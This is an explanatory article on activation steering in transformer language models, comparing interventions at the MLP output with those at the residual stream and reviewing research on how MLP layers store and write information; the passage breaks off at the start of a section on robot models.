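# Steering language models at the MLP output instead of the residual stream

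## Transformer blocks, the residual stream and steering vectors

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost all such models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same design. Each token passes through the blocks as a vector, a long list of numbers. Activation steering changes these vectors while the model runs, most often by adding one fixed vector to them, to make the model write more cheerfully, for example, or refuse fewer requests. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change.

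Anyone steering a language model has to choose a site, the point in the network at which to make the change. Most people choose the residual stream, the running vector to which every part of the model adds its output. A minority change the output of one component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), before it is added to that stream. Tracing the computation through one transformer block shows why the choice might matter, even though only a single addition separates the two sites.

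### One token through one block

The model starts by looking the token up in a table, which gives a vector x of d numbers. In small models d is in the hundreds, in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. Each block then updates x in two steps:

r = x + Attn(Norm(x))

x_next = r + MLP(Norm(r))

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attn, the attention sublayer, gathers information from the vectors at earlier positions and is the only part of the block that uses other tokens. The block adds the result to x to get r. A second Norm rescales a copy of r, the MLP computes a new vector from that copy, and the block adds this vector to r. The sum, x_next, is the next block's x. After the last block, the model applies one more Norm and then a matrix that turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next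 token.

This layout is called pre-normalization because Norm comes before each sublayer. Only the sublayers receive the rescaled copies, and the residual stream carries the sum without rescaling. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses the same equations to describe the typical text-generating transformer.

That running sum is the residual stream, and x, r and x_next are the stream at three successive points. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original embedding (the vector from the table) plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and treats it as a communication channel. The stream itself does no computing. Each layer reads from it through one linear map and writes to it through another, and what a layer writes stays until a later layer removes it. In a model with 12 blocks,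 the last stream vector is therefore a sum of 25 vectors: the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

The MLP output is m = MLP(Norm(r)), the second term of the second equation, before the block adds it to r. The block output, also called the post-block site, is the left-hand side of that equation, x_next = r + m. Both have d numbers, so a vector made for one has the right size for the other. But m holds only what one layer contributes at one position, while x_next also holds every earlier contribution.

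Names vary between papers. Many authors call the MLP a "feed-forward network" or FFN. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses "block" for the attention sublayer, the FFN or the layer's residual stream, so its "block-level steering" covers every site above.

### Inside the MLP

Write h for Norm(r), the vector that the MLP receives. The classic MLP has two weight matrices (the formula omits the constant bias terms of the original design):

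MLP(h) = W_d φ(W_u h)

W_u expands h into a wider vector, typically four times as long as the residual stream vector. The function φ then acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, φ was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, φ(W_u h), is the hidden activation, and each entry is the activity of one neuron. W_d, the down-projection, maps the hidden activation back to d numbers. The MLP output is thus a sum of the columns of W_d, each weighted by the activity of its neuron. The idea that MLPs work as key-value memories starts from this sum.

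Current models mostly use a gated version with a third matrix:

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

The gate projection W_g and the up-projection W_u each map h to a wide vector. The function φ acts only on the gate vector, and the hidden activation is the entry-by-entry product (⊙) of the result and the up vector. So a neuron is strongly active only when its gate and up values are both large. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it can take either sign, because its up value can be negative.

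The gated form comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which compared several choices of φ in a model with d = 768. To keep the number of weights equal, Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 in the gated versions, which have a third matrix. The model's error at filling in missing text, measured as log-perplexity, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU, in which φ(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Gating matters less for steering at the MLP output than for intervening on single neurons, because m is W_d times the hidden activation with or without it.

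Some current models depart from the equations in ways that do bear on the choice of site. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, describes the main ones:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs take the place of the single one and a router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts per layer and runs 9 of them at a time, so m combines the outputs of several MLPs.
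- OLMo 2 places Norm after each sublayer, and Gemma 3 places one before and one after. There a Norm stands between the down-projection and the stream, and a vector added before it will not arrive in the stream unchanged.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with "hyper-connections", which widen the residual stream from one vector per token to several parallel ones and use learned matrices to mix them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. Nearly all the work on steering sites also assumes a single stream.

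### Making a steering vector

A steering vector v is a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside a running model) that shifts the model's behaviour when someone adds a multiple of it. The commonest recipe is the difference of means. One runs the model on a set of prompts that show the behaviour and on a set that do not, records the activation at the chosen site for each, and subtracts the second average from the first:

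v = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it)

In the simplest case, each set holds one prompt. The tutorial *implementing activation steering* subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the result while the model completes a sentence about dogs. The completion describes dogs as "the absolute best", or as "icky" when the sign is reversed. The two prompts in a single pair also differ in many incidental ways, such as word length. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues used models to generate 500 responses for each side.

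A second source of vectors is a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations. Its weight vector points from one class towards the other and can serve as v. However, a direction that detects a concept well may not produce it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added. The same paper reports that the difference of means is more widely used than probe weights, and *DISCO* (2025) cites several studies in which the difference of means also worked better.

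The remaining way to obtain a steering vector is to train it by gradient descent. Training starts with a random vector, which is added at the site and adjusted repeatedly to reduce the difference between the model's output and the desired text, while the model's weights stay frozen. A trained vector is not computed from the activations that the model normally produces at the site. A difference of means is computed entirely from those activations, so changing the site changes what it measures as well as where it acts.

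### Applying it, and other interventions

Steering replaces the activation h at the site with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Methods also differ in which token positions they steer. Activation Addition, an early method, steered a single position, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Rimsky and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every position in the prompt.

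Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model that the prediction error grows with the square of α near zero, and they then observed the same U-shaped curve in real language models. At very large α the curve flattens out, which follows from the block equations. The term αv becomes much larger than everything else in the stream, the final Norm removes its length, and the logits depend only on the direction of v, whatever the prompt was. Any comparison between sites has to account for this, since an α that has a mild effect at one site may severely degrade predictions at another.

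Addition is not the only thing one can do at a site.

- Scaling multiplies the activation by a number, for example to halve what one MLP contributes.
- Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Directional ablation removes only the part of the activation that lies along one direction.
- Clamping holds the activation's coefficient along a direction, or the activity of one neuron or feature, at a chosen value whatever the input.
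- Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from a run on another input, to test what that activation causes.

Unlike the addition of a fixed vector, each of these has an effect that depends on what the activation already contains.

### Why the residual stream became the usual site

Steering works at nearly every point in the network, and researchers have tried most of these points. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) list the residual stream, MLP components and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) as sites used in recent work, with the residual stream among the most common. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also names the residual stream as the usual target.

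The block equations partly explain the preference. Everything that one part of the model passes to a later part goes through the stream, so someone who does not know which component carries a behaviour can still expect to find a trace of it there. A vector added to the stream also reaches all later layers directly. Convenience probably played a part too, because the stream has the same width after every block, and a few lines of code can read or change a block's output in almost any model. *DISCO* also cites some direct evidence, a comparison by Im and Li in which the residual stream was generally the more effective place to steer.

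In an early paper, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested different sites for adding a steering vector. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and d = 768, and kept it frozen. For each sentence, they trained one vector by gradient descent to make the model write out that sentence word for word. They tried adding the vector at the embedding, after the attention sublayer, after the feed-forward sublayer (the MLP), and just before the final matrix that produces the logits. The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia and ran up to 128 words. They scored the results with BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short runs of words and gives 100 for a perfect copy.

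The embedding scored 34 and the final matrix 6.7. Inside the stack, with the vector added at every time step, the scores were as follows:

| Layer (0 to 11) | After attention | After feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.25 | 97.68 |
| 1 | 98.06 | 99.54 |
| 3 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 100.00 | 99.62 |
| 7 | 99.62 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 97.50 | 95.24 |
| 11 | 86.04 | 6.29 |

The choice of sublayer made little difference in the middle of the network but a large difference at the ends. A vector added after the last MLP has no further layer to act on, so it pushes the word scores in much the same direction at every step, which helps little in producing a sequence of different words. When the vector is added one sublayer earlier, the last MLP can still respond to it differently at each position, and the score rises from 6 to 86. The low scores at the embedding and after the first attention sublayer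 are harder to explain. Subramani and colleagues suspected that the embedding captures only low-level information.

The table does not settle whether the MLP output is a better place to steer than the residual stream, because most of the scores are at the maximum. Training can also fit a vector to any site, so the result shows that a good vector exists at each site but is little evidence of whether a difference of activations measured there would work. Adding a fixed vector to m also gives the same sum as adding it to x_next, so the feed-forward column tests the block output just as much.

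The same paper also came closer to current steering practice by averaging the trained vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews. The difference between the two averages could flip the sentiment of other reviews. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes this as the first steering of a concept at run time, and notes that later researchers took their differences directly from the model's activations. The content of a vector then depended on where in the model those activations were taken. This raises the questions of when intervening on the MLP output alone has a different effect from intervening on the whole residual stream, and which of the two gives better control over what the model writes when the effects differ.

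## How MLP layers store information and write it to the residual stream

A steering vector measured at the MLP output can reflect only what that layer adds to the residual stream, so its usefulness depends on what MLPs add. The most influential account describes an MLP as a memory in which each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text so far and, when it responds, adds a fixed vector to the stream.

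### The MLP output as a sum over neurons

The memory account starts from the weighted sum of columns in the classic MLP, m = W_d φ(W_u h). Write k_i for row i of W_u and v_i for column i of W_d. Entry i of the hidden activation is then a_i = φ(k_i · h), and the sum is

m = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

where n is the number of neurons. The key vector k_i determines which inputs activate neuron i, because k_i · h is large when h points in the direction of k_i. The value vector v_i is what the neuron then adds to m. Only the activations a_i depend on the input.

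In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this is almost the formula of a neural memory, an older design that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted average of their values. The weights in an MLP don't have to sum to one as they do in a neural memory, so an input can strongly activate hundreds of neurons or hardly any.

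A gated MLP outputs the same sum with a different activation, a_i = φ(g_i · h)(u_i · h), where g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of the gate and up projections. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) uses this form for current models such as Llama-3 and Qwen3.

The algebra holds for any weights, even random ones. It also does not restrict m, since a layer with four times as many value vectors as dimensions can usually produce a vector in any direction. Calling an MLP a memory is therefore an empirical claim that its individual keys and values have meaning. Adding a steering vector αv to m adds one more term to the same sum, as if the layer had another neuron with value vector v and an activation of α on every input.

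### What activates the keys

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model has d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of the 160 sampled neurons, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified each as shallow (such as the same last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

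The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns were the majority up to layer 9, and semantic ones became more common above it. A test without human labels also suggested this. Deleting the last word of a text changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

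Only one student labelled each neuron, and people are good at finding patterns in small sets of text. The study also covered only the strongest activations, and a neuron may respond more weakly to quite different things. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also fits poorly with the memory account. Some of these patterns were related (one neuron responded both to the word "press" and to news media), but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron adds the same value vector in all those cases.

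### What the value vectors promote

A value vector has d numbers, just like the residual stream, so multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final stream vector into logits gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This is called vocabulary projection. If e_w is the row of that matrix for token w, neuron i adds a_i (e_w · v_i) to the logit of w, if we ignore the final Norm and anything later layers do in response. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so the neuron multiplies the probability of w by exp(a_i (e_w · v_i)) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. For example, if e_w · v_i is 0.5 for "coffee" and the activation is 3, the factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5. The ranking of tokens by score depends only on the value vector, while the activation scales the neuron's effect on all of them.

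Geva and colleagues (2020) used this projection to test whether a value vector predicts the word that follows its key's pattern. For each neuron, they compared the value vector's top token with the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11, reaching at most 3.5%. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words, but it still means that few neurons work as a plain lookup from context to next word. In one of the clearest cases, a value vector in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most, such as "owing in large part".

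*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested the looser idea that each value vector promotes groups of related words. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each of 160 value vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2, and marked the tokens that fitted a pattern shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "burgers" and "sushi". The students did the same with random vectors and complete MLP outputs for comparison. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a concept. For value vectors and MLP outputs, it leaves out concepts consisting of stop words (such as "the" and "of") or punctuation.

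| Vector projected | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Complete MLP outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The top tokens of value vectors fit a concept much more often than those of random vectors in every layer, although most of the value vectors' top tokens in GPT-2 still fit no concept. Geva and colleagues think these figures are too low because the students had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

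The last row matters more for steering at the MLP output. The complete vector m was no more readable than a random vector, even though it is a sum of readable parts. The 2020 study suggests that this is because m combines many value vectors. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any single value vector. Geva and colleagues also found that adding m to the stream usually left the stream's top token unchanged. When it changed, the new top token was rarely m's top token, and far more often a compromise that had been the top token of neither m nor the stream. So the projection of m alone is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on what the stream already contains.

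In their 2022 study, Geva and colleagues also tested whether MLPs work mainly by raising the scores of some tokens or by lowering those of others. They looked at the ten largest terms of the sum in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. The mean score from these terms was 1.3 for tokens that an MLP moved permanently to the top of the ranking and 0.1 for tokens that dropped from the top, which suggests that the latter mostly fell because other tokens rose. In the last few layers, however, some scores were strongly negative. They also raised the activations of ten neurons to make GPT-2 write less toxic text, an early case of steering through individual neurons.

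### Value vectors with several meanings

If one neuron has several meanings, its value vector may be a mixture of several word groups. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating them. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a vector gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. Value vectors that earlier research had linked to a single concept had high kurtosis, with the median at the 90th percentile of neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. Without running the model on any text, ROTATE starts from a neuron's weights and searches for a nearby direction with high kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stand out in that direction and searches again, 50 times per weight vector.

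Avrahamy and colleagues tested the directions by removing one from a value vector, inserting the vector into a prompt that leads the model to put it into words, and counting the resulting tokens. Tokens belonging to the removed direction became 87 to 90% less frequent. When the researchers removed a different direction of the same neuron instead, those tokens became 14 to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. The results come from 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, chosen because vocabulary projection works well in those layers. They are good evidence that a value vector in a fairly recent model can combine separable groups of words. They are weaker evidence about ordinary text, where a neuron that fires adds all of its groups at once.

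A more common remedy for mixed meanings is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each dictionary entry, or feature, has one meaning. An MLP already writes its output as a sum of vectors, so one can ask what the extra network gains. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, put neurons and SAEs trained on MLP outputs through the same set of tests. These are results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

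| Test (higher is better) | Neurons | SAE features | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's summary of a unit predicts when it is active | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| A few units suffice to classify texts | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Separating two concepts that usually occur together | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the first score to 0.772, almost level with the SAE. The SAE's lead was larger on the last test, but Ye and colleagues found that test highly unstable. One of them also judged 50 neurons and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons and 15 of the features.

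The title's "nearly as interpretable" is accurate, but neither type of unit was very interpretable, since the judge could see no pattern in about 70% of the units of either type. A model with random weights scored close to the trained one on the first two tests, so those scores are weak evidence of what the model has learned. These results suggest that researchers should see how far they get with the neurons themselves before they train something to replace them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives much the same advice, but acknowledges that a reasonably complete account of one behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

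### Gated neurons read two directions and can subtract

The labelling studies used models without gating, and gated neurons fit the memory account less well. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined the weights of 12 gated models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. Each neuron has two reading vectors instead of a single key, and in most neurons the two are nearly perpendicular. The activation can also be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its value vector. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. The top tokens of a value vector are therefore not enough to tell whether the neuron will promote or suppress them in a given text.

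Gerstner and Schütze also compared what each neuron reads with what it writes. In the early-middle layers of all 12 models, many neurons add a direction similar to one they detect. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, write along a direction they read, with either sign. The two directions are almost never identical, so these neurons seem to add something related to what they detect, as when "Ireland" in the input leads to "Dublin" in the output. In the last layers the tendency reverses, and more neurons reduce what they detect. Earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gating, had found these reducing neurons mostly in early layers, so results from the older models may not carry over. The analysis uses only the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze left the ablations that would show what the neurons do to future work. They guess that the neurons in the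 early-middle layers carry out the first step in recalling a fact.

### How a model recalls a fact

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the subject (Beats Music) with the relation (ownership). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using, for each model, about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly.

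When a language model recalls a fact about a subject, such as "Iron Man", the process begins at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream at this position onto the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". To find the source of these attributes, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at this position to zero. Zeroing early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

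The model then has to move the information to the last position in the prompt, where it predicts the next token. Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject had its largest effect some layers later and lowered the probability by up to 60%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject.

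Finally, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer had the answer as the top token of its output at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own stream vector, so the attention layers were not simply copying the strongest attribute. But they did depend on the earlier enrichment, since replacing the subject's vectors with versions from early layers made extraction up to 50% less frequent.

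In this account, early MLPs write many attributes of the subject into the stream, and the model later selects the relevant one, mostly through attention. Earlier work based on causal tracing had placed the facts in middle-layer MLPs. For steering, the token position therefore matters as much as the layer. An MLP output at the end of the subject's name is likely to contain many facts about the subject, while one at the end of the prompt is likely to contain far fewer.

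More recent models only partly follow this sequence. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model it tested, with one in the early layers at the subject's tokens and the other in the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt, but attention mattered at both sites as well as the MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. The MLP output therefore isn't necessarily the right place to steer what a model says about a subject.

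### Whether the neurons hold knowledge

A stronger version of the memory account locates a single fact in a handful of neurons. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that two to five "knowledge neurons" express a fact, and that setting them to zero makes the model less likely to state it. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They looked in BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for the neurons behind the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". The search found two neurons, one for singular and one for plural, and it picked out the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Grammatical number was just as localized as facts by the measures Dai and colleagues used.

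Niu and colleagues then set the neurons to zero. Without the plural neuron, the model gave lower probabilities to "these", "both" and "several", as expected, but also to "scattered", which is correct with singular nouns too but occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron seemed to track which words appear together rather than the grammatical rule. The intervention reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, other researchers had found that edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge.

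Hundreds of neurons contribute to each MLP output, so removing one or two should rarely reverse a prediction, whatever they store. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against the idea that MLPs store facts, though it does count against the idea that each fact is stored in a few neurons. The example of "scattered" is harder to reconcile with MLPs storing facts, and it also matters for steering. If MLPs store associations between words, a vector built from their outputs may shift the words that usually accompany an idea without changing what the model treats as true.

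### Moving an MLP output into a new context

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) comes closest to testing an MLP output as a reusable steering vector. The researchers gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one solved example and asked it for the capital of Poland. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary at every layer. The top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18, and the MLP in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw". They saved that MLP's output and called it o_city.

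They then gave the model repeating strings of random words, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model predicts "China" next, and nothing in the text suggests capitals. When they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with o_city, the top token changed to "Beijing". They repeated the experiment with other countries, and with two more vectors, one from a prompt calling for a capitalized word and one from a prompt calling for a past tense.

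| Task | Correct answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Word to capitalized word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The capital's typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd, and it usually rose even when it did not reach first place. The vector also worked on ordinary questions without a solved example. When Merullo and colleagues asked for capitals this way, GPT-2 Medium tended to begin a full sentence and gave the capital straight away in only 5.6% of cases. Replacing the last five MLP outputs with o_city raised this to 33.0%.

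The MLP's output vector must mostly have encoded the step from a country to its capital, because it produced "Beijing" in the new context. If the MLP had simply recognized "capital of Poland" and added a stored vector for Warsaw, that vector would have produced "Warsaw" there too. The same arithmetic is known from older word vectors, in which Warsaw minus Poland roughly equals Beijing minus China. Measuring at the MLP output separates this step from the stream's representation of Poland. The block output of layer 19 is the sum of o_city and a stream vector that represents Poland, and its top token is already "Warsaw". Copying that sum into the new context would have copied the information about Warsaw as well.

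The mechanism also appears to be specific to recall from training. Merullo and colleagues removed MLPs from several models, starting at the top layer, and tested the models on questions with and without the answer in the prompt. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 MLPs reduced accuracy by 17% when the answer was in the prompt and by 73%, to almost nothing, when it was not. The attention layers could still copy an answer from the prompt.

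The experiment has limits as a steering method. Replacing one MLP output raised the rank of the right answer but did not bring it to the top. Getting the full effect meant overwriting a quarter of the model's MLPs, which also removed whatever else those layers would have contributed. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalization but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses, though this may be because the best layers differ between models. Merullo and colleagues also found signs of the mechanism only in one-to-one relations. Relations such as country to official language showed none, possibly because adding a single vector cannot take both Argentina and Mexico to exactly "Spanish" unless the model represents the two countries identically. Most behaviours that people want to steer, such as tone or the refusal of requests, are not one-to-one relations between words.

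## When changing the MLP output differs from changing the residual stream

Merullo and colleagues replaced MLP outputs, but most steering adds a vector to the existing activation. In a transformer with the standard block, adding a vector to an MLP's output is equivalent to adding it to the residual stream just after that MLP. The two sites give different results only if the vector is derived from activations measured at the site, if the intervention depends on the activation it changes, or if the model doesn't use the standard block.

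### Adding a fixed vector

In a pre-normalization block, the block output is x_next = r + m, where r is the stream after attention and m is the MLP output. Adding αv to m gives

r + (m + αv) = (r + m) + αv

The right-hand side is the result of leaving the MLP alone and adding αv to the block output. This MLP affects later layers only through x_next, so the rest of the computation and the next-token probabilities are identical, apart from tiny rounding errors. The proof holds for any v, any α and any MLP. If the same fixed vector at the same strength seems to work better at the MLP output than at the block output of the same layer, the likely cause is a bug.

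The vector does have to enter the stream after the MLP. If it enters before, the MLP reads it too:

x_next = r + αv + MLP(Norm(r + αv))

The blog post *pre MLP steering* steers the output of attention, so the MLP receives the change as input. The result differs from steering at the MLP output by the resulting change in what the MLP computes. Steering the stream as it enters a layer also differs from steering that layer's MLP output, because the change then affects both attention and the MLP.

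Training the vector by gradient descent from the same starting point also produces the same vector at both sites. A small change in m changes x_next by the same amount, so the gradients at the two sites are equal.

A difference of means, however, does depend on where one measures it. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

v_stream = v_r + v_m

where each term is the difference between the two sets of prompts, measured in x_next, r and m. Suppose the prompts that show the behaviour average r = (6, 1) and m = (1, 3), and the others average r = (2, 1) and m = (1, 1). Then v_m is (0, 2) and v_stream is (4, 2). The extra (4, 0) comes from the embedding, the earlier layers and this layer's attention. A researcher can measure v_m and add it to the stream, or measure v_stream and add it to the MLP output, and only the choice of measurement will matter.

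The two vectors usually also differ in length. According to *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), the residual stream in pre-normalization models grows roughly in proportion to depth, which dilutes each layer's contribution, and later layers learn to produce larger outputs that still have some influence. The same α therefore gives a different steering strength for v_m than for v_stream.

### Interventions that depend on the activation

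Scaling, ablation and clamping all replace an activation h with Ah + b, for some matrix A and vector b. At the MLP output, this makes the block output r + Am + b. At the block output itself, it gives A(r + m) + b. The second expression minus the first is

(A − I)r

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Adding a fixed vector means A = I, and the difference is zero. For any other A, the difference depends on r, which is everything the stream held before the MLP ran.

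For example, suppose a model has two dimensions, with r = (4, 1) and m = (1, 2), so the block output is (5, 3). Let u = (0, 1) be the direction of some concept. The table shows the resulting block output.

| Operation | At the MLP output | At the block output |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2u | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Remove the part along u | (5, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Clamp the part along u to 3 | (5, 4) | (5, 3) |
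| Double | (6, 5) | (10, 6) |
| Set to zero | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Removing u from the MLP output leaves the component of 1 that earlier parts of the model wrote in that direction. Clamping the component to 3 at the block output changes nothing here, because it is already 3. The same clamp at the MLP output raises this layer's contribution from 2 to 3, so the total becomes 4. To make the total 3 on every input, a clamp on m would need a different value for each r.

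The two sites differ most when their vectors are doubled. Doubling the MLP output m strengthens one layer's contribution. Doubling the residual stream after a block doesn't change the next sublayer's input, because Norm removes the vector's length, but it halves the relative weight of everything later layers add at that position. Doubling the stream after the last block has no effect, because only the final Norm and the vocabulary matrix are left.

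Scaling the MLP output m by 1 + c is the same as adding cm, a steering vector that points along whatever the MLP computed for that prompt. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one scaling factor for every attention output and MLP output at every token position of the smallest GPT-2, and compared this with training a vector at each of those points. In one task, the prompt made a false statement about a capital city that conflicted with what the model had learned. The other task asked which of two people receives a book. Scaling did about as well as added vectors at switching the answer while leaving other tokens alone. The vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but lost much of that effectiveness on new ones, probably because they have many more parameters. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer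 GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, scaling needs 912 parameters and added vectors need about 1.46 million. Both tasks ask the model to choose between two answers that the prompt or its training already supplies. Scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component writes, so it is less likely to help when the desired behaviour is absent from the component's output.

The same pattern holds when we replace an activation with one from another run. If r′ and m′ are the values in the other run, replacing the MLP output gives r + m′, while replacing the block output gives r′ + m′, which discards everything this run had accumulated at that position. With r′ = (0, 2) and m′ = (2, 0), the results are (6, 1) and (2, 2).

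Even addition depends on the activation if its strength α does. Some methods set α as a fraction of the activation's length so that the push is equally strong, relative to the activation, on every input. In the example, the MLP output m has length 2.2 and the block output has length 5.8, so a push of half the activation's length is 1.1 at the MLP output and 2.9 at the block output.

The site also limits the information available to an adapter, a small trained function that computes its change from the activation at that site. Suppose another prompt gives r = (2, 2) and m = (3, 1). The block output is again (5, 3), so an adapter there has to make the same change for both prompts, while an adapter at the MLP output can make different changes. If two prompts instead have the same m but different r, only an adapter at the block output can treat them differently. In a real model, r determines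 m, so a large enough network might be able to work out m from the block output, but adapters are usually far too small to do this.

### Zeroing the two sites in robot models

A comparison between models can easily mix the two intervention sites, as a study of robot control shows. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened on five vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They used hooks, pieces of code that intercept a module's output while the model runs. In most of the models, they hooked the layer output, which is the full residual stream after the block.

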